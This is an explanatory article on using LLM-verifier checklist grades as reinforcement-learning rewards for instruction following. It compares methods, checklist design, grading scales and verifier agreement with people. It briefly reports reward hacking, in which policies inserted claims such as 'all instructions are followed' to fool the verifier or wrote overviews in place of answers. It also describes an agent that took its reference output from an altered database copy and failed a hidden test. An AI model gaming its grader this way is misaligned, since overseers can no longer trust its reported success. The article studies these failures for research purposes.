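# Graded checklist judgments by LLM verifiers as reinforcement-learning rewards for instruction following, and how reliable they are

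## Why instruction following is graded with checklists

Instruction following is a large language model's ability to produce text that does what a written prompt asks, including side conditions such as length, format, tone and what to leave out. Developers improve this ability partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores therefore need to reflect whether a response followed its instruction. Since 2025, several research groups have computed these scores from checklists. Each checklist contains the requirements in one instruction, and a second language model grades the response on each of them.

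### One instruction, two kinds of demand

*ACE-RL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a 3,000-word story about a young, struggling couple, with an ending in the manner of O. Henry, whose short stories are known for ironic reversals. In "The Gift of the Magi," a wife sells her hair to buy a chain for her husband's watch, while he sells the watch to buy combs for her hair. Suppose the user also forbids the word "poor."

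A few lines of code can check two of these demands by counting the words and searching for "poor". A person or a model has to read the story to check the ending, because no set of phrases marks an ironic reversal. A story can contain "little did she know" and have no twist, and a good twist is rarely stated outright.

Rewards that a program can check have worked very well in other areas. In mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and in coding, it runs tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, points out that the approach does not carry over directly to instruction following, because checking whether a response fully follows a hard instruction is itself hard. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) argues that a model trained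 only on instructions that code can check learns about exact answers and formatting but nothing about topic or style. In the story example, any 3,000-word text without the word "poor" would earn full marks.

An alternative is a holistic judge, a model that reads the whole response and returns one verdict or score, such as 7 out of 10. A holistic judge can take the story's ending into account, but its score is hard to interpret. A 7 could mean a fine story of 1,200 words or a dull one of the right length, and *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) calls overall scoring opaque for similar reasons. The judge also has to decide which qualities count and how much, and it may decide differently for the next story. Language models are also unreliable at some checks that are trivial in code, such as whether a letter occurs at least three times.

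A checklist splits the request into separate requirements. For the story, it might require that the text be about 3,000 words long, avoid the word "poor", center on a young couple short of money, end with a reversal, and set up that reversal earlier. Each item can go to whatever checks it best. The method in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* generates a small program for any item that code can decide exactly, and averages the program's result with a language model's score. Chen and colleagues score length with a formula and use a language model for the rest.

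Qin and colleagues tested whether people judge responses more consistently when the judgment is split into separate questions. Three experts in language processing rated five models' responses to 50 instructions, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then by answering yes/no questions about each requirement. The researchers converted both sets of ratings into comparisons between pairs of models (better, equal, worse) and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.284 for the overall scores and 0.532 for the yes/no questions. The gap is large, though 0.532 is still only moderate agreement. The order of the tasks may also explain part of the gap, because the experts already knew the responses when they answered the questions.

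A comparable result for language-model judges comes from medicine. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) paired practitioner-approved answers to health questions with altered versions, and had judges of various sizes score both from 1 to 10. Judges of every size preferred the approved answer more often when they had a checklist, and small judges improved most. Because the judges still gave each answer a single score, the experiment is stronger evidence for writing the criteria down than for grading them one by one.

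The case for checklists is strongest when an instruction makes several distinct demands. But *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports that on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general conversation, training with a conventional reward model (a network that outputs one learned quality score) beat training with checklists by a wide margin.

### Policy, reward and verifier

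In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions in each situation, and a reward is a number that rates the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are switching the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The thermostat starts by switching at random and gradually comes to favor the actions that earn more reward.

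With language models, the policy is the model in training, the situation is the prompt, and the action is the entire response. The model usually receives one reward for the whole response, however long, so a 3,000-word story gets a single number with no indication of which paragraph deserved it. The quality of that number matters because the training algorithm has no other information about what the user wanted.

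The verifier is the language model that gives the grades behind that number. Given the instruction, the policy's response and the checklist items, it judges whether the response meets each item. Verifier and policy are normally separate models, and the verifier's weights stay fixed while the policy trains. In principle one model can fill both roles, and Chen and colleagues also tried a version of ACE-RL in which the policy trained on its own grades.

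Most of the methods discussed here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each instruction, the policy writes a group of responses, 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues and 32 in ACE-RL. The verifier's grades determine each response's reward, which GRPO compares with the group's average. If four stories earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, so training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. Older algorithms trained a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that GRPO drops the critic, which is typically as large as the policy, and estimates this baseline from the group's scores instead.

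GRPO compares responses to the same instruction, so the reward has to separate good responses from bad ones. A group of weak stories still provides a training signal if some score higher than others, but a group in which every story scores 7 out of 10 provides none. Chen and colleagues found that a holistic judge's rewards varied much less within a group than ACE-RL's did, and they take this as a sign that the judge could not tell the responses apart. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a verifier that graded at random would also produce varied rewards, and a wide spread is useful only if the grades are right.

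### From evaluation method to training signal

Checklists were first used in this field to test finished models. The tests available in 2023 had the same divide as the story example. IFEval, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, was limited to 25 types of instruction that a program can verify, while MT-Bench used a language model to judge responses as a whole.

InFoBench, which appeared in January 2024, covered both kinds of demand with a single format, the yes/no question. Experts broke its 500 instructions into 2,250 of these questions. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary of the overall sentiment. Its eight questions range from counting (are there exactly ten reviews?) to judgment (does the summary capture the key points?). Grading is strict, so if even one of the ten reviews runs to two sentences, the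 answer to that question is no. A model's score is the share of all questions answered yes.

Qin and colleagues also showed that a language model could do the grading cheaply. Grading their 50-instruction sample took the human experts 24 hours and cost $1,416. GPT-4 graded it in one hour for $19.40, with 89% accuracy measured against the experts' majority vote.

Experts still had to write the questions. TICK, which Cook and colleagues published later in 2024, removed that step as well. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes it as extracting a flat checklist directly from the user's instruction. One model could then write the checklist and another could grade responses against it, without human involvement.

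Training needs more grades than any panel of experts could supply. In ACE-RL, each training step uses 64 instructions with 32 responses each, and the average checklist has 5.48 items. That comes to roughly 11,000 item grades per step and more than two million over a 200-step run.

Checklists moved into training as a way to extend the verifiable rewards used for mathematics and code. According to Lambert, researchers in late 2024 and 2025 wanted to apply such rewards to prompts without clearly verifiable answers, and checklists offered criteria that were nearly verifiable. Gunjal and colleagues formally treat a mathematics reward as a checklist with one item, whether the answer matches. Four methods for training with checklists followed within five months.

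- **RLCF (July 2025)**, short for Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback, gave every item a score from 0 to 100 and used the weighted averages to choose the better of two responses, then trained the policy on those preferences, with no GRPO involved.
- **Rubrics as Rewards (July 2025)** put the checklist inside the GRPO loop, so that each newly written response earned its own reward, using yes/no criteria for questions in medicine and science.
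- **ACE-RL (September 2025)** applied the idea to long-form writing and introduced a middle grade for requirements that a response meets only in part.
- **RIFL (November 2025)**, the training method in *AdvancedIF*, brought human experts back in, using their checklists to train the model that writes checklists and their labels to train the verifier, and it rewarded a response only if it met every item.

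The four differ in task, in grading scale and in how grades become a training signal, so a finding about one may not hold for another. Most of what researchers know about how reliable verifiers are comes from yes/no items, and grading a yes/no item about a drug dose is fairly different from grading a three-level item about the ending of a story.

### The three-level reward and how it can fail

In ACE-RL, the verifier grades each checklist item as fully met (1), partially met (0.5) or not met (0). The checklist reward is the unweighted average of these grades.

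The middle grade suits a story that has a twist, but one readers can see coming from the second page. Under InFoBench's strict rule, that story fails the item. Averaging over items is also lenient, since a response that meets four out of five requirements still earns some credit. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, regard this partial credit as the main attraction of grading by several criteria, because the policy gets a signal to improve on before it can satisfy all of them at once. Whether the leniency helps or hurts in practice is disputed.

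Such a reward can go wrong through a poor checklist, through a wrong grade, or through a policy that learns to obtain wrong grades.

A poor checklist omits something the user wanted, or states it so vaguely that no grader could apply it consistently. If the checklist for the O. Henry story doesn't require the twist to follow from the plot, a story that ends with an unrelated meteorite strike can still pass. Qin and colleagues found such vagueness in the easier half of their own benchmark, where one question is whether a questionnaire is "helpful" to hotel guests.

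The verifier can give a wrong grade even when the checklist is good. It may miss a subtle reversal, or accept a story that merely tells the reader how surprised everyone was. The second error, false credit, is probably more dangerous in training. GRPO makes responses graded above average more likely, so an undeserved high grade reinforces whatever the response did to get it, while an undeserved low grade mostly wastes a good example. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* notes, citing earlier work, that false positives often damage reinforcement learning more than false negatives do.

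If verifiers erred at random, much of the error would cancel out over enough grades. But when some feature of the response causes the error, the policy can learn to produce that feature. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving, or while worsening, what the designers wanted it to measure. Reward hacking differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. Here the reward itself is the wrong target, and as Lambert explains, the policy does get better at earning it, even on new prompts.

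In early checklist training experiments by He and colleagues, the policy began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the verifier into granting high rewards. In early experiments with RLCF, another checklist method, policies sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. Perhaps the checklists failed to require a full answer, or perhaps the judge accepted a description of one.

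## Writing the checklist

A training set contains tens of thousands of instructions, and each needs its own checklist. In most methods, a language model writes the checklists before training starts, and they stay the same while the policy changes. A badly written item therefore distorts the reward for as long as its instruction is in use.

### From chat logs to checklists

For ACE-RL, Chen and colleagues took instructions from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations between people and chatbots. After removing duplicates, they used Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, to pick out requests likely to need answers of more than 2,000 words. The same model then wrote a checklist for each instruction, producing a training set of about 32,000 examples.

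Chen and colleagues prompted the model to analyze the instruction briefly and then write two to eight questions, each about a single aspect and answerable with one of the three grades. Explicit items restate what the user asked for. Implicit items cover what a good answer would normally include, "even if not explicitly requested by the user." The researchers added implicit items because requests for long texts leave many requirements unstated. For example, someone who asks for a 3,000-word story rarely specifies that the characters should keep the same names throughout. When the user gives no target length, the model predicts a suitable range.

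Some implicit items are hard to argue with. Surge AI, a company that supplies expert-written training data, gives the example of a restaurant manager who wants a schedule for a staff that includes people with religious dietary restrictions. The schedule shouldn't assign those employees to prepare pork, even if the manager doesn't say so.

An example from ACE-RL's training data is more doubtful. A user wants a layout for a home storage server with 18 disks and 17 drive bays. The user prioritizes protection against data loss, efficient use of space and low cost, and says performance is not a significant concern. Yet one of the eight generated items is whether slower or smaller disks are "appropriately segregated" to limit their effect on the main storage's performance and reliability. A design that sensibly ignored performance might fail this item, or pass it on reliability alone.

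Another item requires efficient use of space "while considering future expansion or hot spares" (spare disks that take over when one fails). The user had said only that some bays *may* stay free for this. If every disk needs a bay, leaving one free means leaving out two disks, which is hard to reconcile with using the space efficiently. Two storage engineers could defend opposite grades, so it isn't clear what a correct grade from the verifier would be.

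The model can also leave an explicit instruction out of the checklist. In another published example, a user wants to explore a fictional country ruled by a "god king" and says not to write a story yet. The model's analysis mentions this restriction, but none of the five checklist items tests it, so a response that went straight into a story could earn full marks.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, took a stricter approach to yes/no checklists. Their prompt bars any question that isn't essential to a correct response, even if a "yes" would probably indicate a better response. That rule would likely have removed the item about disk performance. It would also remove many of the questions that distinguish a good story from one that merely follows the instructions. The rule suits Dash and colleagues' data, in which every instruction contains explicit constraints that code can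 check.

### Listing the ways a response can fail

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compares two ways of generating checklists for its method, RLCF. In the direct method, a model extracts a checklist from the instruction. This is simple, but the items may add little to the instruction itself. In the candidate-based method, four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters first answer the instruction, producing responses of varying quality. A 72-billion-parameter model then reads these responses and lists the ways a response can fail, each of which becomes a checklist item.

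The researchers rated both kinds of checklist by hand for 50 of the easier InFoBench instructions and had GPT-4o rate them for all 500. The ratings below are percentages.

| Quality | Direct, rated by hand | Candidate-based, rated by hand | Direct, rated by GPT-4o | Candidate-based, rated by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows naturally from the instruction | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
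| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| One aspect per item | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Chosen as the better checklist | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |

Human raters and GPT-4o both favored the candidate-based checklists overall, but they differed on individual criteria. The human raters rated these checklists more comprehensive, while GPT-4o rated them less comprehensive. The human raters also scored them much higher for limiting each item to one aspect, whereas GPT-4o gave both methods nearly perfect marks. The two evaluations cover different sets of instructions, which may account for some of this. Still, the gap between the human score of 68.0 and GPT-4o's 98.6 is wide enough to suggest that GPT-4o overlooks compound items, which would make it a poor check on the quality of generated checklists.

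The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each kind of checklist, with a judge scoring every item from 0 to 100. On FollowBench, which tests instructions with increasing numbers of constraints, the share of responses meeting every constraint was 71.4% before training, 72.8% with direct checklists and 75.3% with candidate-based ones. The average score on IFEval, the benchmark of code-checkable instructions, was 77.3 before training, 76.9 with direct checklists and 78.6 with candidate-based ones. On InFoBench the two methods scored about the same, at 84.3 and 84.1. The differences are small, and the researchers say that their IFEval results vary somewhat from model to model. They also suggest that candidate-based checklists may help simply because they contain more new information for a model already trained to follow instructions.

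In the candidate-based method, the generator also gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. For the request "make a sentence with 'dense'", containing the word is weighted 100 and being a coherent, grammatical sentence is weighted 75. A question about how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects incident command in the fire service has five items, weighted 100, 90, 80, 75 and 75. The two items weighted 75 check that the response is concise and free of irrelevant information. The user mentioned neither requirement. The five weights are so close together that they have little effect. The main item, explaining the effects of dyspraxia, makes up 24% of the total, compared with 20% if all five counted equally.

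*QUBRIC* (2026) uses a coarser scale with more contrast, in which critical items weigh 3 and optional ones 1. ACE-RL has no weights. QUBRIC also finds items by comparing responses, but it compares one from a stronger "teacher" model with one from the policy. Explicit constraints become critical items, and content found only in the teacher's response suggests others. This directs the reward toward things the policy doesn't yet do. The danger is that something the teacher chose from many valid options, such as putting a dog in a story, becomes a requirement.

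### Learning from experts' checklists

To train a model to write checklists as experts do, He et al. collected thousands of expert-written checklists through Surge AI and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on them. They compared the model's checklists with expert checklists held out from training, using a language model to decide which items had the same meaning.

They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of generated items that the experts also wrote) with recall (the share of the experts' items that the generator also wrote). Fine-tuning raised F1 from 0.639 to 0.790. If precision and recall were equal, about a fifth of the generated items would still match nothing in the expert checklist, and the generator would miss about a fifth of the experts' items.

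Some of the unmatched items may be good ones that the expert didn't think of. But under RIFL's all-or-nothing reward, a single unwarranted item can make an otherwise perfect response lose the entire reward. He et al. tested the effects of their verifier and reward formula on training, but not the effect of the better generator.

### What makes an item gradable

A verifier has the best chance of grading an item correctly if the item tests one thing, leaves little room for interpretation and follows from the instruction. Experts don't always manage this either. One expert-written checklist from He and colleagues concerns a list of hikes in the Ozarks, a highland region of the central United States. Its second item is whether the response has sections with the trail name "in a bolded, italicized, and underlined header." The response in question had bold headers without italics or underlining,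 and the annotator marked the item as failed. The item could be rewritten as four:

- Does each hike have its own section, with the trail name as its header?
- Is each header bold?
- Is each header italicized?
- Is each header underlined?

Each question now has a clear answer, and the grades show what went wrong. But the split also makes headers count for more in a plain average, because they are now four of the ten items instead of one of seven. The same response, which met the other six items, would drop from 0.86 to 0.80.

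For a related reason, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, warn against splitting items mechanically. They argue that an item should be the smallest *meaningful* unit, because with smaller items a response can earn credit for superficial similarities to a correct answer while being confidently wrong. This rule is the first of four design decisions behind ComplexConstraints, a set of prompts and yes/no checklists written by experts at Surge AI.

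The second is to write items for what the user wants, which may differ from the literal request. Surge AI gives the example of a user who wants file extensions but asks how to get the last three characters of each filename. An item that requires the last three characters would reward an answer that fails for extensions like .jpeg and .c. To avoid this, the experts read several model responses and restate the user's goal in their own words before writing items.

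This differs from the guesswork that produced the disk-performance item because the filename user states the goal outright, and the literal request fails to achieve it. In the disk example, the added requirement concerned something the user had called unimportant. Dash and colleagues give a simpler example of an item that doesn't follow from the instruction. If the user wants exactly three bullet points about Paris, without the word "travel", the checklist shouldn't include "Is the response engaging?"

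The third decision is to test every item on a verifier before using it. The expert grades a reference response by hand and checks whether the verifier gives the same grade. If the grades differ, the expert looks for ambiguity in the item and rewrites it. Then the expert edits the response so that the correct grade flips, and checks that the verifier's grade flips too. One item required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the verifier flagged the phrase "his heart." The experts fixed this by specifying poetic alliteration, the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds.

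The experts also put the right answer into factual items, so the verifier only has to compare it with the response. *QUBRIC* likewise aims for items that can be graded from their own text and the response, without outside knowledge. The expert tries each item on a few versions of one response, which catches ambiguities that a style guide would miss. This testing can't cover everything, because the policy will go on to write many responses that nobody anticipated.

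The fourth is to adjust the difficulty of the prompts so that strong models sometimes succeed, since GRPO needs responses that differ in reward. Each prompt has between 10 and 40 items, so responses rarely meet all of them. A model that met each item 95% of the time would meet all 20 items on a checklist only 36% of the time, if its failures were independent. Averaging over the items still gives a response that meets 28 of 30 a higher score than one that meets 15.

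### Does expert writing pay off in training?

Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on about 900 of these prompts, using the share of items met as the reward and GPT-5-mini as the verifier. On held-out prompts, the average share of items met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A Qwen3 model roughly 60 times larger reached 73.9% without this training.

Results on other benchmarks are more informative because the policy can't benefit from having seen the same style of checklist. On AdvancedIF, the benchmark of He and colleagues, the share of responses meeting every item rose from 28.2% to 36.6%. On MultiChallenge, which tests long conversations, the score rose from 41.1% to 51.2%. The biggest improvement there was in remembering earlier instructions, which rose from 23.6% to 45.7% even though every training prompt was a single message.

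Mehta and colleagues say that AdvancedIF was designed independently and that different people wrote its checklists. However, Surge AI also supplied the experts who wrote AdvancedIF's prompts and checklists, so MultiChallenge is probably the better test of whether the gains transfer.

The experiment shows that training on these checklists works, but not that it works because experts wrote them. Mehta and colleagues ran it once and did not train a second policy on the same prompts with model-written checklists. They leave open which of their design decisions matter for transfer. To support expert writing, they cite RubricBench, a 2026 benchmark that found the same judge about 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written checklists than with model-written ones. That difference is large, but it is in how well a judge evaluates responses and is not direct evidence of what a policy learns.

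### Checklist quality and verifier quality

Dash and colleagues varied both the source of the checklists and the verifier. They trained Cohere's Command R7B on prompts containing constraints from the same 25 types that IFEval tests. Because the dataset records which constraints each prompt contains, they could use those constraints as a perfect checklist. They compared this with checklists written by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, and by Command R7B itself before training. The verifiers, two open-weight OpenAI models of different sizes, gave yes/no grades.

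IFEval scores after 200 training steps were as follows.

| Source of the checklist | GPT-OSS-20B as verifier | GPT-OSS-120B as verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 75.07 | 80.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.41 | 84.00 |
| True constraints | 85.90 | 86.58 |

The policy scored 73.89 before training and 87.20 after training with a reward computed entirely by rules, which removes errors in both the checklist and the grading.

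Better checklists improved results with both verifiers, especially the smaller one. Replacing the policy's own checklists with the true constraints added 10.8 points with GPT-OSS-20B and 5.6 with GPT-OSS-120B. Switching to the larger verifier added 5.9 points with the policy's own checklists but only 0.7 with the true constraints. A plausible explanation is that precise items require a less capable verifier, since a strong one is needed mainly to make some sense of vague items. The smaller verifier with the true constraints slightly outperformed the larger one with DeepSeek-R1's checklists.

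The smallest gaps are weak evidence. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score near 85 has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and Dash and colleagues report the best run from several learning rates for each setting. The larger pattern is less likely to be chance, but it comes from constraints that code can check, such as word counts and required keywords. Nobody has a list of true constraints for a request like an O. Henry ending, so the bottom row's comparison can't be made there.

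A good checklist also couldn't make up for a very weak verifier. When Dash and colleagues used the initial policy to grade responses against DeepSeek-R1's checklists, the trained policy scored 73.83, about the same as before training.

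## Grading an item as fully, partially or not met

The verifier gives each item on an instruction's checklist a numerical score. ACE-RL's verifier is Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model about a thirtieth the size of the model that wrote the checklists.

### One call to the verifier

The verifier prompt that Chen and colleagues published contains the instruction, the policy's response and the checklist. For each item, the verifier first writes a short analysis that must refer to specific parts of the response and the instruction. It then rates the item "Fully Met", "Partially Met" or "Not Met" and puts the rating between a pair of tags, so a program can extract it and convert it to 1, 0.5 or 0.

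Suppose the policy answers the O. Henry request with a story about Daniel and Rose, a couple who each secretly take an evening job to pay for an anniversary dinner. On the anniversary, both have to work. For the item about the ending, the verifier might quote the scene in which Rose ties on her apron while Daniel clocks in across town, note that the story already reveals both jobs on the second page, and grade the item "Partially Met".

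The reward uses only the rating, not the analysis the verifier writes before it. Writing that analysis may help the verifier rate more accurately, and a developer can read it later to see how the verifier reached its rating. But a muddled analysis that ends in the right rating produces the same reward as a careful one.

The paper is ambiguous about how many items the verifier grades at a time. In the reward formula, the grade of an item is

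s(y, c) = f(T, I, y, c), which is 0, 0.5 or 1,

where f is the verifier, T the prompt template, I the instruction, y the response and c a single item. Read literally, this means a separate call for every item. The published prompt, however, has a slot for the whole checklist, and its output format repeats "for all questions". The prompt is the better guide to what Chen and colleagues ran, so the verifier probably graded all of a response's items in one call, with the formula as shorthand.

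Grading each checklist as a whole takes 2,048 calls per training step, one for each response. Grading each item separately would take about 11,000 calls, and each call would have to include the story again, which is several thousand words long.

Grading the whole checklist in one call may also change the grades, because the verifier grades each item after writing its judgments of the earlier ones. If those were favorable, it may grade the next item too leniently. Errors on the same response would then tend to go in the same direction. Suppose each of five grades is typically off by 0.2. If the errors are independent, the average grade is typically off by about 0.09, but if the verifier makes the same error on all five, the average is off by the full 0.2. However, a verifier that sees the whole list can recognize that a flaw belongs under one item and avoid penalizing it under two.

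### Two meanings of "partially met"

Chen and colleagues give two inconsistent definitions of the middle grade. In the main text, a response partially meets an item if it addresses the item to some extent but is incomplete or contains minor errors. In the prompt, the response must have "noticeable strengths but also significant areas for improvement". A response whose only flaw is a minor error therefore fits the first definition but not the second.

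The table below applies both to four items for the story about Daniel and Rose.

| Item | What the story does | Grade by the paper's text | Grade by the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the story center on a young couple short of money? | Their money troubles drive every scene | 1 | 1 |
| Does it end with an ironic reversal? | It has one, but readers can guess it from the second page | 0.5 | 0.5 |
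| Do the characters keep the same names? | Daniel becomes "David" in one sentence | 0.5 | 1 (closest fit) |
| Does it avoid the word "poor"? | The word appears a dozen times | 0 | 0 |

The wrong name is a minor error, so the third item gets 0.5 under the definition in the paper's text. Under the prompt's wording, the closest grade is "Fully Met", since one wrong name in 3,000 words is hardly a significant area for improvement. Grading this item by the prompt instead of the text raises the story's average from 0.5 to 0.625.

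The prompt's three definitions leave gaps, so a verifier sometimes has to choose the closest one. A response is "Fully Met" only if it "completely and excellently satisfies the criterion", and "Not Met" only if it "completely fails" to do so. Read strictly, none of the three definitions fits the story with one wrong name, or a feeble attempt that has no noticeable strengths but isn't a complete failure. The word "excellently" also mixes how well the story is written with whether it did what the user asked. A dull story about a struggling couple fully meets the first item according to the paper's text, but a verifier following the prompt could reasonably mark it down.

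The verifier is given only its prompt, so the definitions in that prompt are the ones that shaped the reward. The prompt for writing checklists contains the same three definitions, so at least the model that wrote the items and the model that graded them were given the same scale.

Partial credit doesn't make sense for some items. If the story used "poor" only once, a verifier might call that a minor error and give 0.5, even though the user banned the word outright. Partial credit does suit the item about the ending, because a reversal can be done more or less well. ACE-RL applies the same three grades to both kinds of item.

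### Yes or no

A yes/no verifier has to locate only one boundary, between met and not met, which is easier to define than the two boundaries in a three-level grade. Its grade records whether the response met the item, but not how far the response exceeded or fell short of it. If Daniel and Rose's guessable ending fails, the policy gets the same reward on that item for a weak twist as for no twist.

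Rounding introduces a new error. Near the boundary, a slight change in how the verifier reads the story can move the grade by a whole point, whereas a three-level verifier's grade would usually move by half a point.

Verifiers also disagree about yes/no items. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a test on 65 questions about AI research, with 931 yes/no criteria written by experienced researchers. Different judge models gave the same answer 78.5% of the time (kappa 0.53). They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with 14–15% of those about listing things or going into depth. Agreement evidently depends a good deal on the type of item, even when the scale has only two grades.

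### A score from 0 to 100

RLCF uses a much finer scale. Its judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, generates 25 scores from 0 to 100 for each item, and RLCF averages them. Daniel and Rose's ending might average 60, and a revised version that hides the second job until the last page might average 80. A three-level verifier could easily give both endings 0.5.

However, the mean doesn't separate how well the response did from how uncertain the judge was. A mean of 60 could come from 25 scores near 60, because the judge rated the twist as mediocre, or from 15 scores of 100 and 10 of 0, because the samples disagreed about whether the story had a twist. Nobody can write a useful definition for each of 101 levels, so the difference between a 60 and a 68 depends largely on how the judge tends to use the scale. Averaging 25 samples reduces random variation but does not correct a consistent bias.

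For some items, RLCF also runs a program and averages its result with the judge's score, which weakens the exact check. If a story must not use the word "poor" but uses it once, and the judge misses it and scores the item 90, the program's score of 0 lowers the average only to 45, so the story gets nearly half credit for a requirement it has certainly broken.

RLCF can tolerate quite a lot of this because it uses the scores only to pick the better of two responses, so a judge that gave every response ten extra points would not change the choices. It also keeps only the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item. However, the method takes a lot of compute, and grading is the slowest part of the pipeline. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports that using far fewer than 25 samples lowers accuracy only slightly. With all 25, ACE-RL would need more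 than fifty million item grades instead of about two million.

### A score from token probabilities

A verifier can also give a finer score without repeated sampling if each grade is weighted by the probability the verifier assigns to it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Suppose that just before rating the ending, the verifier assigns 50% to "Partially Met", 40% to "Fully Met" and 10% to "Not Met". For a weaker story, the last two probabilities are swapped. If the verifier always writes its most likely rating, both stories get 0.5. With weighting, the first gets 0.65 and the second gets 0.35.

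*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a general method based on this idea. The verifier rates on a 20-level scale, with levels written as letters so that each one's probability can be read off directly. The score is the sum of each level's value times its probability, averaged over several criteria and repeated evaluations. The verifier needs no extra training.

Their tests concern AI agents, not checklists for written responses. The verifier scores two trajectories side by side, each a record of what an agent did while attempting a task. In one example, the task was to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. The other stopped waiting, added indexes to a copy of the database, and got its reference output from the copy. The second agent's query failed the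 hidden test. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare this pair 100 times.

| Scoring method | Correct trajectory scored higher | Tie | Incorrect trajectory scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest score, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Probability-weighted, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Probability-weighted, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The ordinary judge gave both trajectories the same score in 88 cases and ranked them correctly in the other 12. Probability weighting removed every tie, giving 69 correct verdicts and 31 errors. If the 12 correct verdicts stayed correct, it broke 57 of the ties correctly and 31 incorrectly. Breaking the ties at random would give about 56 correct verdicts in all. In training, a tie gives the policy no information about which response is better, whereas a wrong ranking pushes it toward the worse one.

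This pair was chosen as an illustration. On a larger sample from Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the ordinary judge tied on 26.7% of comparisons when it evaluated each pair once. Raising the number of score tokens in the calculation from 1 to 20 increased the weighted method's accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. The gain is modest, and Kwok and colleagues point out that a finer scale gives the verifier no new information about the trajectory; it only keeps distinctions that rounding would remove.

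Applying the method to a checklist would introduce two errors that ACE-RL's coarse grades partly avoid. One, already present in RLCF's means, is that a verifier split evenly between "Fully Met" and "Not Met" produces the same score, 0.5, as one that is certain of "Partially Met".

The other comes from GRPO, which divides each response's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Four equally good stories might score 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 because of noise in the probabilities. After the division, the first story has an advantage of about +1.4 and the last about −1.4, the same as if they had scored 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. If the verifier gave all four the same coarse grades, the policy would correctly learn nothing from them. Coarse grades only help if the verifier applies them consistently, since a single inconsistent grade also breaks the tie.

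The method also needs access to the probabilities. Kwok and colleagues had to find a workaround for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose public interfaces don't provide them. ACE-RL wouldn't have this problem, because anyone can run Qwen3-8B and read its probabilities.

### Does a middle grade lower agreement with people?

It does in the two studies that made the comparison, although some of the drop is an artifact of how they measured agreement.

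*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, compares yes/no grading with a three-level scale for "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports. People wrote all of its 101 requests, which range from business planning to consumer questions, and its 2,593 checklist items. The researchers had reports from OpenAI's, Google's and Perplexity's agents graded on both scales and compared three judge models with human graders. Macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each possible grade, was about 0.72 to 0.76 for yes/no grades and 0.53 to 0.57 for three-level grades.

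Three grades are harder to match by chance than two, which could explain part of the drop of nearly 0.2. If all grades were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.50 with two grades and 0.33 with three. Using the midpoints of the two ranges, the judges' agreement was about 48% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement on the yes/no scale and about 33% on the three-level scale. This correction is crude, since the grades were surely not equally common, but it suggests that the middle grade reduces agreement by less than the raw figures imply.

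Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, found the same pattern in 3,695 judgments of 12 research reports. All three judges had a higher average macro-F1 on the yes/no scale. The judges hadn't graded any better, because the yes/no grades came from the three-level ones, with "partially satisfied" counted as unmet. If a person chose "partially satisfied" and the judge chose "not satisfied", merging the two grades removed the disagreement.

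Merging grades also differs from asking a yes/no question. A verifier that can choose "partially" may give that grade to Daniel's wrong name, and merging then turns it into a 0. The same verifier might well accept the slip and answer yes if it could only choose yes or no. Anyone switching ACE-RL to yes/no grades would have to choose between the two procedures, and that choice could make the reward stricter or more lenient.

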